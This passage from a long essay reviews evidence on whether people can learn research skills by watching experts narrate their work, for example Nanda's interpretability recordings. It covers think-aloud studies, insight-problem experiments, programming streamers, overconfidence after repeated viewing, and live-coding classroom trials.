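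Bazerman relied mostly on what the physicists told him, although he noticed no obvious difference between their accounts and what he saw. Inglis and Alcock (2012) got a closer view in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* by recording the eye movements of first-year undergraduates and research mathematicians as they judged whether purported proofs were valid. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features, meaning the symbols, as Alcock explains in a summary for Oxford University Press (2016). The mathematicians more often looked back and forth between consecutive lines, presumably to check that one followed from the other. A narrator might do this many times without mentioning it.

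The mathematicians also sometimes disagreed about whether even a short proof was valid, so a viewer should treat one narrator's doubts about a long paper as one opinion.

It is less clear whether experts skim. When Mejía-Ramos and Weber surveyed mathematicians, 92% agreed that they commonly skim a proof in a respected journal for its main ideas before reading it line by line. But *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, a 2018 report, tracked experts' eyes as they read entire research papers and found no evidence of skimming. People may read more carefully when they know their eyes are being tracked, or they may be wrong about their own reading habits. If they are wrong about their habits, a recording of an expert reading is better evidence of how experts read than the expert's advice, though a narrator with an audience also has a reason to be thorough.

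A reader's purpose may affect how they read a single proof less than it affected which articles the physicists chose. *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found negligible differences between people reading to check a proof and people reading to understand it. Some other eye-tracking studies cover only students, including the 34 participants in *How Do We Read Formal Claims?* None of these studies covers machine-learning researchers, whose papers usually depend more on experiments and plots than on proofs.

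### Asking a language model instead

Language models can now provide much of what viewers felt was missing from Nanda's first read-along. The viewer who struggled with induction heads wanted more examples, clearer maths and links to the other papers Nanda mentioned. The reader who had forgotten tensor products needed a definition and someone to correct their working. A recording covers only what its narrator thought to explain, but anyone can paste the paper into a chatbot and ask for these things as often as they like.

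Nobody seems to have measured whether people watch fewer read-alongs as a result. Total views of the first one rose about sixfold between Nanda's 2023 and 2025 interviews, and chatbots were common by 2025. That suggests people still wanted to watch it, but a running total can only go up, and the video might have had more views without competition from chatbots.

A language model can't so easily replace what the narrators knew from doing the work. Nanda's doubts about the timing of induction heads came from his own experiments, and a reader would not have learned of them from the paper alone. Now that he has written them down, a model can repeat them, and a reader who asks which parts of the framework paper to skip may get Nanda's advice without attribution. If nobody has commented on a new paper, the model can still make a reasonable guess about what matters, and it could rerun an experiment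 with a different learning rate if the code is available. But it can't report what the authors tried and left out unless they have told someone.

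## What experts say while they work and what they leave out

Viewers of a research recording depend on the narration for most of what happens between one plot and the next. Its reliability depends on how much of their thinking researchers put into words and whether talking changes that thinking. Nobody seems to have tested either with interpretability researchers, so most of the evidence comes from people solving puzzles in laboratories or streaming programming, art or games.

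Psychologists long distrusted people's reports of their own thinking. In 1923, Karl Lashley accepted introspection as a preliminary survey but said that objective measurement had to follow. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that critics were treating very different kinds of report as if they were the same. They proposed treating speech, like eye movements, as data that a theory of thinking has to account for, without assuming that people describe their own minds correctly.

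### Saying, translating and explaining

In their theory, people can report what they are attending to at the moment. The effect of reporting it depends on how much extra work they do to turn it into speech. At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the speaker just says it. At Level 2, it is in some other form, such as an image, and the speaker translates it. At Level 3, the speaker does something the task didn't require, such as working out a reason. The theory predicts that Levels 1 and 2 may slow people down but won't change the course of their thinking, whereas Level 3 can.

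Suppose a researcher is looking at a heatmap of one attention head, with a row for each position and brighter squares where it attends more. A head that attends to the previous token produces a bright stripe just below the diagonal. These invented lines show how the same moment might sound at each level:

| Level | What the speaker does | Narration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says words already in mind | "Previous token... no, not down there." |
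| 2 | Puts an image into words | "Bright stripe under the diagonal, gets smeary lower down." |
| 3 | Explains | "I'm checking this head because a clean stripe would mean it finds the previous token. The smear suggests it struggles later on, where neighbouring positions look alike." |

A newcomer would learn most from the last line, but the researcher could have done the work without ever thinking it. Speech that stays closer to the thinking is often hard to follow. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) give the example of someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head, who says "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". Only a listener who knows the problem can work out that 144 is 6 times 24 and 720 is 30 times 24.

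Putting thoughts into words can also lose a lot. Karlsson's *When is it better to think without words?* retells the mathematician Jacques Hadamard's account of working on a problem about infinite series. Hadamard pictured a ribbon that was thicker where the terms were possibly important. He also saw something like equations, but they were too blurred to read. It is hard to imagine what he could usefully have said if he had streamed that session.

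Experimenters who want people to think aloud try hard to stop them from explaining. They tell people to concentrate on the task and not to describe their thoughts to anyone. Ericsson and Simon also recommend practice problems, because the habit of explaining is so ingrained, especially in students. Teaching videos encourage this habit because viewers want reasons. When Garrett Baker complained that Nanda hadn't explained the code that Copilot filled in, he was in effect asking for more explanation, or Level 3 verbalization.

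A narrator can drift into Level 3 without explaining anything, by mentioning only what viewers might find interesting. Ericsson and Simon give the example of experimenters asking drivers to report every hazard. Besides driving, the drivers had to keep checking whether what they saw counted as a hazard.

People who explain themselves also tend to choose more orderly strategies, because these are easier to communicate. If the same is true of research, Nanda may work more methodically on camera than alone. He says his most productive approach is to plot things while confused and see what turns up, which is hard to justify coherently as he goes.

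### Whether talking changes the work

To test whether talking while working affects performance, researchers usually give the same task to people who talk and people who stay silent, then compare how well they do. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a 2019 review by Double and Birney, relies mainly on a 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best, who pooled 94 such studies with nearly 3,500 participants. People who merely thought aloud did about as well as people who worked in silence. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, or about 0.1% of the variation in scores, and allowing for differences such as whether the task was visual did not change the conclusion. People who had to describe or explain their thinking did better than silent people. Talking of any kind tended to make the task take longer.

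The theory predicted this. Ericsson helped write both the theory and the test of it, but the test covers many studies, and an average so close to zero makes a large effect on ordinary tasks unlikely.

At least one study is an odd exception. Fox and Charness (2009), in *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes*, gave 30 younger and 31 older adults a short form of Raven's Matrices, a reasoning test made of abstract patterns. Thinking aloud raised the older adults' scores by the equivalent of about 11 IQ points but didn't improve the younger adults' scores. Fox and Charness tested whether talking helped the older adults ignore irrelevant information, found no evidence that it did, and left the result unexplained.

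Godfroid and Spino (2015), in *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think-Alouds and Eye Tracking*, object more generally that an ordinary statistical test that finds no difference doesn't show that there is none. To support a claim of no difference, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether any effect is smaller than a limit they set in advance. This objection applies less to the pooled result than it would to a single small experiment. But an average over many tasks can hide a few on which talking does real harm to performance, and those might include the tasks that matter most in research.

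### Problems that need a new idea

Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, thought insight problems might be among them. In an insight problem, people usually get stuck and then suddenly see the answer. For example, a father dies in a car crash, his injured son is rushed to hospital, and the doctor gasps, "This child is my son!" The doctor is the boy's mother. Someone who has assumed the doctor is a man can't solve the problem by reasoning more carefully from that assumption.

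In the first two experiments, students had six minutes to work on each problem. After two minutes, the experimenters stopped them for a minute and a half. During the break, one group wrote down how they had been trying to solve the problem, while another did a crossword. The writing group solved 35.6% of the problems in the first experiment and 37.3% in the second, while the crossword group solved 45.8% and 47.5%. In the second experiment, a group who worked without a break solved 51.2%, so the crossword hadn't helped and writing about the problem had apparently done harm.

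Ericsson (2002) discussed such results using his and Simon's theory, in which reporting thoughts is harmless when people express them freely. That could account for the first two experiments, since the writers had to recall and describe their strategies. It explains the other two less well, because the experimenters used something close to the standard think-aloud instructions, asking students to say whatever crossed their minds without planning it. Talking still made the students worse at insight problems, but not at problems of similar difficulty that they could solve step by step. In the fourth experiment, silent students beat talkers by 35 percentage points on insight problems and by less than two points on the others.

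The 35-point figure probably overstates the usual effect. Schooler and colleagues had chosen the three insight problems on which writing had done the most harm in the earlier experiments. The samples were also small, with about 40 students in the third experiment and 80 in the fourth.

Their explanation is that talking draws attention to the thoughts people can put into words, at the expense of ideas that are still forming. This fits a 1937 observation that people thinking aloud often go quiet just before they see the answer. In the 1993 experiments, the experimenter reminded people to keep talking if they were silent for more than 15 seconds. Streamers get no such reminder, but a long silence on a stream is awkward enough to have much the same effect.

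In the fourth experiment, some students also got a hint to try another approach if they felt stuck. The hint didn't help with the insight problems. Among students who got it, talkers did worse than silent students even on the step-by-step problems, by 29 points. Schooler and colleagues suspect that these students had started treating ordinary problems as possible trick questions and were searching their memories for something they had missed. If so, the harm from talking depends on how someone approaches a problem as well as on the problem itself. Researchers never know in advance which kind of problem they have, so they may often approach problems the way these students did.

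Later experiments disagree. Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025) review them in *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* and find no obvious difference in design that explains why. In 2013, Fleck and Weisberg found that people who talked solved insight problems as often as those who stayed silent. In 2010, Gilhooly and colleagues found that the effect depended on whether a problem was spatial or verbal, with talking somewhat impairing people on spatial problems and somewhat helping them on verbal ones. If that holds more widely, talking while working may hinder interpretability researchers, who spend much of their time looking at plots. Ball and colleagues found that people did better on insight problems while repeating a fixed string of numbers aloud, which suggests that talking about the problem does the harm, rather than speaking itself.

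In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, Kiyokawa and Dienes reanalysed the earlier data using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, so it can distinguish evidence against an effect from too little evidence to tell. Kiyokawa and Dienes concluded that some studies had wrongly reported that talking did no harm.

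Macchi and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 120 students in four groups of 30. The insight problem was a deer made of five lines, and students had to move one line so that the deer looked in another direction. It was solved by 17 of the 30 silent students and 4 of the 30 who talked. The other problem was a sum with letters in place of digits, which 9 of the 30 silent students and 24 of the 30 talkers solved.

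These are very large differences, but they come from only one problem of each kind, and the participants who talked had to explain their procedure as well as think aloud. Nkenguruke (2026) tested the two separately in a student thesis, *The impact of different verbalization protocols on insight problem solving*. Neither clearly changed how many problems people solved, although talking slowed them down on spatial ones. With only 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

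Talking seems to do little harm to step-by-step work such as tracing a bug, and may even help. It probably does some harm when a person needs to see a problem differently, but the size of that effect is very uncertain.

### Narrating for an audience

Andy Matuschak's *Could streaming help convey tacit knowledge?* describes three long work sessions that he streamed publicly, one spent writing about a disagreement he had with a book, one reading a review paper, and one building a prototype of an interface. He found it surprisingly easy to concentrate, even for more than five hours.

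Matuschak found narrating tiring, and he couldn't mull over a problem while doing it. When he got stuck, he sometimes had to alternate between thinking and talking. Explaining why he was confused could clear things up, much as programmers find bugs by describing their code to a rubber duck. But some trains of thought were too unformed to explain, and he thinks trying to make them intelligible can damage them.

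He also felt pressure to get unstuck much sooner than usual, by giving up or switching strategy. Off camera, he has often broken through a block after hours or even weeks. The insight experiments provide no evidence about such long efforts, because participants had between four and ten minutes for each problem. A viewer who sees a researcher abandon an idea after a few minutes may think experts normally do this when they're stuck, although it is partly a response to being watched.

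Matuschak vaguely felt that he was performing, and he worried that this would make him afraid to do things that were hard or weird, or that he didn't understand, though he thought he might get used to it. He was also wary of how satisfying it was to end the day with a finished video. His projects are long, and on most days he has nothing to show. Someone who gets used to that satisfaction might begin to prefer work that fits into a session.

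This is one person's account of three streams, and Matuschak doesn't know how much viewers learned from them. But it covers long, open-ended work, which the laboratory studies mostly don't.

### Reasons people give for their choices

When a narrator does explain a choice, the explanation may be wrong. In the best-known argument for this, published in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed that people explaining their behaviour afterwards were no more accurate than observers at identifying what had influenced it. This suggests that people often guess at their own reasons much as an onlooker would.

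Schooler and colleagues describe an older experiment that shows how this can happen. In 1931, Norman Maier gave people a hint for an insight problem and made it look like an accident. People who said they had solved the problem in steps also mentioned the hint. Those who said the answer came to them suddenly gave no sign of having noticed it.

Ericsson and Simon replied that inaccurate reports come from asking people for information they never attended to. They can't remember it, so they infer it. Experimenters often make this worse by waiting until the end of a long session to ask a general question, such as how someone did the tasks. By then, people remember few of the details and have to piece together an answer.

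A recording has an advantage over an interview because the narrator is talking about something still in mind. Ericsson and Simon also offer a way to judge what people say. If someone merely agrees that they used subgoals, that's weak evidence that they did. If they immediately name specific subgoals that fit the rest of what they did, the answer is much harder to explain any other way. By the same standard, a narrator who says "I usually start with the attention patterns" is giving a theory about himself, whereas a viewer can check "I was going to plot the attention, but the loss is still falling, so I'll wait" against the screen.

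The reply explains when people go wrong, but much of Nisbett and Wilson's point still holds. A researcher can't report what led them to choose one experiment over another if they never noticed it, however soon they speak.

Giving reasons can also change what people choose. Schooler and colleagues summarise a study by Wilson and Schooler in which people rated several strawberry jams. Those who just tasted and rated the jams agreed quite well with the experts at Consumer Reports. Those who first wrote down reasons for their preferences agreed little with the experts, but their ratings closely matched their reasons.

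Having to justify each choice probably catches some bad ideas, but a narrator who explains every plot before making it may come to favour plots that are easy to justify.

### What twenty streamers said and didn't say

In *Streamers Teaching Programming, Art, and Gaming*, Drosos and Guo studied what streamers put into words. They used 20 archived videos totaling about 23 hours, five each from web development, data science, digital art and gaming. Each video was by a different person, and the channels had between 155 subscribers and 4.7 million in April 2021.

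Two researchers watched each stream as an apprentice might, looking for moments when the streamer explained something about the field, showed how to solve a problem, or reflected on their own thinking. They found four kinds of unplanned moments that could teach a viewer something.

- **Errors.** A web developer ran into a broken configuration file while putting a site online, fixed it on camera and apologised at the end for the mess. The top-voted comment said that watching the streamer deal with "typical everyday issues" was the best part.
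- **Improvised examples.** A data scientist analysing results from the Women's World Cup wrote code to collect some missing data from the web, then found that he'd had the data all along in another table. He left the code in as an example of web scraping. An artist drew some deliberately bad sketches to show where beginners go wrong.
- **Tangents.** The same data scientist noticed a score of 13–0 and searched the news to make sure it was real. A programmer deleted a block of code with a keyboard shortcut, realised that some viewers might not know it, and stopped to explain.
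- **Advice tied to the work.** After a tedious search for missing data, another data scientist said that without it he might have been about to publish before realising that 20 million people were missing.

Viewers' questions in the chat prompted some of these moments, but many came from the work itself. The 13–0 score is perhaps the example closest to interpretability. It is an unlikely subject for a planned lesson, but it shows a researcher checking a strange number before relying on it.

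Drosos and Guo also noticed moments when a streamer could have taught something and didn't. They sorted these by three reasons Horvath and colleagues had given for why knowledge stays tacit.

The first is "pattern irreducibility", which means that an expert can recognise a pattern but can't reduce it to a rule. The example is again the World Cup data scientist, who looked at the raw tables, then made a few plots in quick succession to get a feel for the data, and never said why he chose those plots.

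General advice isn't much use when the right choice depends on too many details. One gamer warned that the strategy on screen suited only that situation. Another admitted that it was hard to teach anything beyond "winging it" for one boss fight.

The last reason is routinization, where someone has done something so often that they no longer think about it. An artist told viewers who wanted to draw better eyes to draw 100 of them. A gamer told viewers to use a certain move "PROPERLY" but didn't explain how.

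The unexplained plots matter most for research recordings, since Nanda works by making one plot after another. It isn't clear why the data scientist didn't explain his. Drosos and Guo didn't interview the streamers, and they say only that some of the missed opportunities may be due to tacit knowledge. The data scientist may have had a good reason for each plot and not thought to mention it, in which case a viewer could have learned it by asking. But if he had no reason that he could put into words, the question might have led him to make one up, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect.

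Drosos and Guo don't report how often each kind of moment occurred, and they didn't test whether viewers learned from any of them. All 20 streamers set out to teach, so they probably explained more than a researcher mainly trying to get a result would.

### What narration covers in a research session

Narration seems to cover debugging best, because debugging is mostly step-by-step and errors give the narrator plenty to react to. Nanda's search for the cause of the loss spikes is a good example. But a narrator can't mention a mistake he hasn't noticed, such as the one MadHatter seems to have found in the code.

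A narrator can also report options they consciously weigh. Ericsson and Simon point out that when experts think aloud, they voice planning, evaluation and reasoning that contribute to their better performance. So when Nanda hesitates between two experiments, a viewer may well hear most of the reasons for the choice.

Narration is much worse at showing where the options came from. People can report what they retrieve from memory, but not how they retrieved it. When Nanda uses his usual toolkit, viewers can hear which plot he wants next, but probably not why he thought of that one rather than others. The more practised he is, the less he has to deliberate, so he may explain some of his most skilled choices the least.

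The recording partly makes up for this because it keeps the order of the plots even when he says nothing about it. A viewer can pause before each one, guess what he will do next and compare. The comparison shows where the viewer's choices differ from his, though it doesn't reveal his reasons.

It is harder to learn from a recording how a researcher gets unstuck. Talking may interfere with the thinking this takes, and an audience gives the researcher a reason to move on early. Some of the thinking also happens off camera, between sessions or over several weeks, and the viewer sees only the researcher coming back with a new idea.

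## Experiments on learning by watching

The only direct evidence that people learn from research walkthroughs is viewers' own reports. One of the most specific came from Garrett Baker, the viewer who wanted Nanda to explain Copilot's code. He wrote that the first research recording had taught him a lot about designing experiments and that he had spotted some possible mistakes in his own. When Nanda asked about them, Baker said the main one was running experiments without any theory of how the network did its task. He would multiply weight matrices together and graph the results, which sometimes produced an interesting picture, but without a hypothesis to test, he didn't know what to do next.

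Nanda thought this was only part of the lesson. Forming and testing guesses is a good way to work, he replied, but it is much easier once you know something about the problem, and sometimes you start out knowing nothing. For example, he had not expected the modular addition network to use trigonometry. In such cases, a researcher can apply the standard tools without a hypothesis and form one from the results. He called this approach valid but harder. Baker had been doing something similar but never formed a hypothesis. He had noticed a real weakness in his work, but he may have drawn too strict a rule from one session, and he found this out only because he described it in a comment and Nanda replied.

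Baker named something he used to do and now thought was wrong, but many viewers report only what they noticed. In *Watch Andy Matuschak write notes*, a thread on a forum for users of a note-taking app, one viewer called Matuschak's video strangely engrossing. The viewer noticed that Matuschak would start a note, reconsider it, abandon it and come back to it later, and that he remembered far more of the book he was writing about than the viewer would have. These are good observations, but nobody in the thread mentions taking notes differently afterwards.

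Matuschak only half believes people who tell him that they learned from the note-writing stream, and he wonders how far they are deluding themselves. He is sure that watching is very inefficient, and asks how much insight a viewer gets per minute. Conley published his list of tacit knowledge videos partly to test whether they were much use, and he asked readers for anecdotes. In the comments, he said that he was still unsure of their benefit and that people might simply enjoy the novelty. One reader wrote that watching an expert had given them a good feel for solving hard Sudoku puzzles, though timing them on a few puzzles could have tested this.

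More anecdotes would not settle the matter, because people who got nothing out of a long video rarely say so, and people who benefited can't know what they would have gained by reading the notebook or spending the same time on their own experiment. People can also feel that they have learned something when they haven't. A controlled study could address these problems by randomly assigning people to a research recording or an alternative, then giving everyone the same new research task. No such study of research recordings has come to light, in alignment or any other field. The closest experiments used darts, programming lectures and school exercises.

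### Confidence after repeated watching

In *Easier Seen Than Done*, Kardas and O'Brien (2018) ran six experiments, with 2,225 participants in total, to test whether repeated watching makes people overconfident. They first surveyed 500 people about how they learn new skills. Of these, 69% most often learned by watching others, and 72% thought this was the most effective method.

In the first experiment, about 1,000 people rated their chances of pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes on the first attempt, on a scale from 1 to 7. People who had seen a video of the trick once gave themselves 3.1 on average, and people who had seen it 20 times gave themselves 3.9. Others read written instructions or waited, for five seconds or a minute, and the extra time made no clear difference to their ratings.

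Kardas and O'Brien then compared confidence with performance on three tasks. Participants again watched a clip of a few seconds, either once or 20 times. In the darts experiment, some people predicted their score and others threw a dart. In the other two, everyone predicted how they would do and then tried the task.

| Task | Predicted after 1 viewing | Predicted after 20 | Actual after 1 viewing | Actual after 20 |
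|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing one dart (points out of 100) | 34.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Moonwalking (average rating by 100 judges, 1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze on a trackpad with the controls reversed (% match) | 56.4 | 67.8 | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The extra viewings raised people's predictions in every experiment, but they didn't clearly change performance on any of the tasks. They may still have had some effect, since the maze data are consistent with a true gain of up to about seven points. But people who had watched 20 times predicted scores about 11 points higher than people who had watched once, so even a seven-point gain would be smaller than they expected.

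The overconfidence was fairly modest. Even after 20 viewings, people rated their chances of doing the tablecloth trick slightly below the middle of the scale. If research recordings have a similar effect, viewers are more likely to underestimate how much practice they still need than to think they are experts.

Kardas and O'Brien ran another experiment to find out where the confidence came from. They showed 400 people the tablecloth video, but cropped it for half of them so that they could see the table and not the performer's movements. When the performer was visible, people who had watched 20 times thought they had learned more than people who had watched once (2.95 against 2.15 on a 7-point scale). With the cropped video, the difference was small enough to be chance. Viewers had to be able to follow the steps for repeated watching to make them more confident. A research recording shows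 each line of code as the researcher writes it, so it may be particularly good at making people feel that they could do the same.

The last experiment tested ways to correct the illusion. Visitors to a science museum in Chicago watched someone juggle three bowling pins 20 times. They then spent a minute writing out how the juggler did it, reading the pins' weight and measurements, or holding the pins without trying to juggle. Only those who held the pins lowered their estimate of how much they had learned, from 3.1 to 2.2.

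By analogy, someone who summarizes a research recording may stay as overconfident as before, and would find out more by opening the notebook and trying to change something. The analogy is loose, because a written account of juggling leaves out how heavy the pins feel, whereas someone trying to explain a piece of code may well discover that they don't know why a line is there. Kardas and O'Brien cite earlier research in which people who tried to explain how something works often found that they understood it less well than they had thought.

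Repeated watching also seems to affect how people judge others. Wald (2020) found that people who had watched a successful performance 20 times were more critical of someone else's failed attempt than people who had watched the performance once, and that trying the task themselves made them less critical. Someone who has spent many evenings watching Nanda make quick progress could similarly become impatient with a colleague whose experiment is going slowly.

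The videos in these experiments were not much like research recordings. Participants watched the same few seconds of a physical skill repeatedly, without commentary. Kardas and O'Brien also compared 20 viewings with one rather than none, so their results don't show whether people learned something from the first viewing. They accept that watching is better than doing nothing and suggest it might help people learn faster once they start to practise, but they did not test this.

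### Watching someone write code

Live coding is much closer to a research recording. An instructor writes a program in front of a class while explaining their thinking, and often runs into errors and fixes them. The usual alternative is to explain finished code, so comparing the two is rather like comparing Nanda's recording with a talk through his notebook.

Many teachers are convinced that live coding is better. Galaxy Training Network's *Live Coding is a Skill* (2022), a guide for instructors, calls it one of the most effective ways to teach new computational skills. It cites studies including Marc Rubin's 2013 experiment, one of the first controlled comparisons. Two groups in an introductory C++ course learned from live coding and two from finished code. They got similar grades on assignments and exams, but the live-coding groups did significantly better on the final project, which Rubin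 graded for correctness and clarity.

Good working habits presumably matter most in a large project, so this result is the most encouraging sign that watching an expert may improve those habits. But Rubin did not measure them. He only guessed that live coding might have improved students' debugging and testing.

Later comparisons were less encouraging. In 2020, Adalbert Gerald Soosai Raj and colleagues reported a randomised experiment with 180 students taking an advanced data structures course in India. Students who saw finished code improved slightly more between tests before and after the teaching than students who watched live coding, though the difference could have been chance. Live coding did reduce extraneous cognitive load, the mental effort that goes into following the presentation instead of learning the material.

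Another study, by Sheng-Rong Tan and colleagues in 2016, used recorded videos, as a research walkthrough does. After 18 weeks, students were better at writing programs, but their understanding of the concepts had not improved. The study had no comparison group, and most people get better at writing programs during an 18-week programming course. The videos therefore may not have caused the improvement, though it is the kind one would hope for from watching someone work.

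### Whether students copy what they see

If live coding teaches people how to work, it should change how they write programs, even if the finished programs are no better. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues looked for this effect in an online Python course for beginners at the University of California, San Diego, in *The Impact of a Remote Live-Coding Pedagogy on Student Programming Processes* (2023). The same instructor taught two sections with the same slides, except for the four to six code examples in each lecture. One section watched the instructor write the examples from scratch, and the other saw finished, annotated versions.

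The course software saved students' code every time they ran it, producing about 150,000 snapshots. Shah and colleagues used the snapshots from six assignments to measure whether students built their programs in small steps, how much they struggled with the same type of error, and how often they put print statements inside their functions. A print statement displays a variable's value as the program runs, which helps locate bugs. The instructor had used print statements this way in the live-coding examples but not in the finished ones.

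The live-coding students had such print statements in 19% of their snapshots, compared with 17% for the other students, and made slightly fewer repeated errors. They did better on all five measures of how students worked but worse on all four grades, averaging 73 on the final exam against the other group's 76. All of these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The experiment could have missed a real effect. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that live coding could have raised final exam scores by at most about four points out of 100. The result for print statements is less certain. The true difference could be as large as 0.4 standard deviations, which would be a respectable effect for a change in teaching style.

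The data on working habits were also noisy. Students could do the assignments in pairs and get help from teaching assistants. Nearly all kept their cameras off during lectures, so some of the live-coding group may not have been watching. Halfway through the term, the instructor also taught both sections about working in small steps and debugging with print statements, which may have reduced the difference between them.

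*An Empirical Evaluation of Live Coding in CS1* (Shah, Hogan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison in a classroom and dealt with several of these problems. It compared 110 students in a live-coding section of a first programming course ("CS1") with 115 who saw finished code. This time the students did nine programming tasks alone and under supervision. Most tasks took ten minutes, and the longest took 40. In one, students had to find the error in a function that ran normally but gave the wrong answer.

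Again, neither how students worked nor their grades differed significantly between the groups. Students chose their own section in both experiments, though without knowing how the instructor would teach it. In the classroom version, the two groups had nearly identical prior grades and programming experience. A hidden difference between the groups could have cancelled out a benefit of live coding, but there is no particular sign of one.

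Shah and colleagues also asked the classroom students about the lectures. More of the live-coding students said that they had seen step-by-step development, debugging and testing, all of which the instructor had deliberately demonstrated. But they didn't do these things noticeably better themselves. Similarly, a viewer's accurate account of how Nanda works in a research recording may not mean that the viewer has become better at research.

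More of the live-coding students also said that the lectures were too fast, didn't hold their attention and made it hard to take notes. Viewers can pause a recording, which should reduce the problems with pace and note-taking. Better notes alone may not help students learn more, though. In a 2025 experiment, software that let students capture an instructor's code without typing it reduced their mental workload and improved their notes, but did not significantly affect how much they learned.

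An instructor at another public university in the United States taught the same introductory course in two consecutive quarters, once with live coding and once without. Here too, students said that live coding helped them learn, and most wanted to keep it, but the two groups' exam and assignment scores did not differ significantly.

### Getting viewers to do something

One explanation for these results is that students were only watching. In *Live But Not Active*, Watkins, Settle and colleagues (2025) tested live coding in which an instructor writes and discusses code without giving the class anything to do. They taught one topic to over 100 students and found no significant difference in learning between this and showing finished code. Students in the live-coding sessions were much more likely to type the code themselves, and typing was the only sign of engagement associated with a difference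 in learning. But students chose whether to type, so that difference may be due more to which students typed than to the typing itself.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Active Live Coding in CS1* (Shah, Rexin and colleagues, 2025) tested adding activities to live coding in a Java course whose students mostly had some programming experience already. In one section, 348 students stopped during the live coding to do a small task, discussed it with each other and then watched the instructor solve it. The 185 students in the other section only watched. The activities made students more engaged, both at the time and afterwards, but had no significant effect on their learning or on how they programmed.

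This result is surprising because similar changes have worked in other subjects. Shah and colleagues describe a one-week physics experiment by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues in which students made predictions, solved problems and discussed them instead of listening to a lecture. Those students did significantly better on that week's exam. One possible reason is that programming students already get a lot of practice outside lectures, so a few extra minutes in class add little. If so, adding an exercise to a research recording might help someone who only watches more than someone who already runs experiments every day.

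The same explanation could apply to live coding in general. Students in the online course also had weekly programming assignments, labs and an interactive textbook, and the code examples took up only a fraction of the lectures. Changing how the instructor presented the examples could easily make no visible difference, even if students learned something from each one.

In each comparison, an instructor explained the code to both groups of students, and both presumably learned from the explanation. The results suggest that watching the code being written added little to that explanation, but they don't show that watching is useless. A well-annotated notebook might therefore teach a viewer about as much as a research recording in much less time, which is a form of Matuschak's worry about insight per minute.

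### Explaining why as well as how

An annotated notebook could also include the researcher's reasons. Some evidence on whether reasons help comes from research on worked examples, which are problems shown with their solutions. An ordinary worked example gives the steps. Tamara van Gog, Fred Paas and Jeroen van Merriënboer also tested a process-oriented version, which explains why an expert would take each step and how they would choose it.

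In an experiment published in 2006, students learned to find faults in electrical circuits. Studying worked examples was generally more effective than solving the problems unaided. Adding the expert's reasons to the examples made students put in more effort but did not improve their performance on new faults.

In 2008, the same researchers reported what happens when students get the reasons first and plain solutions later. The results broadly fitted their prediction. At first, students given the reasons performed better for the effort they put in. Later, those who kept getting the reasons did worse by that measure than those who had switched to plain solutions. Once someone understands why an expert takes a step, rereading the explanation takes up attention without helping. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect, because help that is good for novices hinders them as they improve.

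This makes it hard to narrate a recording for everyone. A newcomer may want a reason for every line of code, while a colleague who knows the library well would probably find that tedious. Viewers can skip ahead, but they can't always tell in advance which explanations they don't need. In the circuit experiments, the researchers also prepared the reasons beforehand, so students could rely on them more than viewers can rely on a live narrator's.

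Learners may do better if they supply the reasons themselves. Shah and colleagues cite work by Lauren Margulieux and Richard Catrambone in which students who explained the subgoals of the problems they had completed did better on later tasks than students who explained nothing. A viewer can do this with any recording, but nobody tells them when their explanation is wrong.

### Whether visible mistakes help

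Nanda hoped that one benefit of his recording would be to show how often things go wrong. Two experiments with schoolchildren support a similar idea, with some caveats.

In 1987, Dale Schunk, Antoinette Hanson and Paula Cox showed children who were struggling with fractions videos of other children solving fraction problems. Some saw a "mastery model", a child who solved everything easily and sounded confident. Others saw a "coping model", who made mistakes and expressed doubts at first but gradually improved. The children then practised, and those who had seen a coping model became more confident and better at fractions. In a second experiment, several mastery models worked about as well as coping models, and a single mastery model was the least effective. The children saw the coping models as more like themselves, which may be why they benefited more from watching them.

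Martine Braaksma, Gert Rijlaarsdam and Huub van den Bergh tested the importance of similarity more directly in 2002. Secondary school students learning to write short argumentative texts watched pairs of other students do the task, one better than the other. The experimenters told some to concentrate on the weaker model and others on the stronger one. When the task was new, weak students learned more by concentrating on the weaker model, and good students by concentrating on the stronger one.

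In both experiments, the people on screen were the viewers' peers, but Nanda is not a newcomer's peer. Even when he spent 15 minutes stuck on the loss spikes, he already knew the software and the standard things to try. Seeing that experts have trouble too probably reassures some viewers, but a beginner might learn more at first from a recording of another beginner, and there are hardly any of those in alignment. Someone who has done a few projects may benefit more from focusing on what Nanda does well.

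The coping models also solved their problems in the end, whereas Nanda apparently never found his bug. His viewers therefore missed the successful end of the search, which is probably the part the schoolchildren learned most from.

Evidence from adults learning to program provides little support either. In the online Python course, the instructor sometimes made mistakes during live coding and showed how to locate them. The live-coding students still struggled with repeated errors about as much as the other students did. On one measure of repeated errors, where lower is better, they scored 0.32 for type errors (using the wrong kind of data), and the other students scored 0.34. Some of the instructor's mistakes may have been too easy to teach much, since an instructor who makes a mistake on purpose already knows the answer.

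Even if seeing mistakes doesn't make people better at fixing them, it could give them more realistic expectations. Kardas and O'Brien showed only successful performances. They suggest that watching people who are unskilled or still learning might change how viewers rate their own chances, but they didn't test this. It seems plausible that someone who has watched Nanda lose fifteen minutes to a training problem will be less discouraged when a similar problem takes them an afternoon.

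Schunk's children and the museum visitors also needed different kinds of help, because the museum visitors had too much confidence, while the children had too little and gained some by seeing someone like them succeed. A recording might give useful confidence to viewers who tend to give up early, but make others overconfident if they tend to assume that research is as easy as Nanda makes it look.

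### How far these results apply to research

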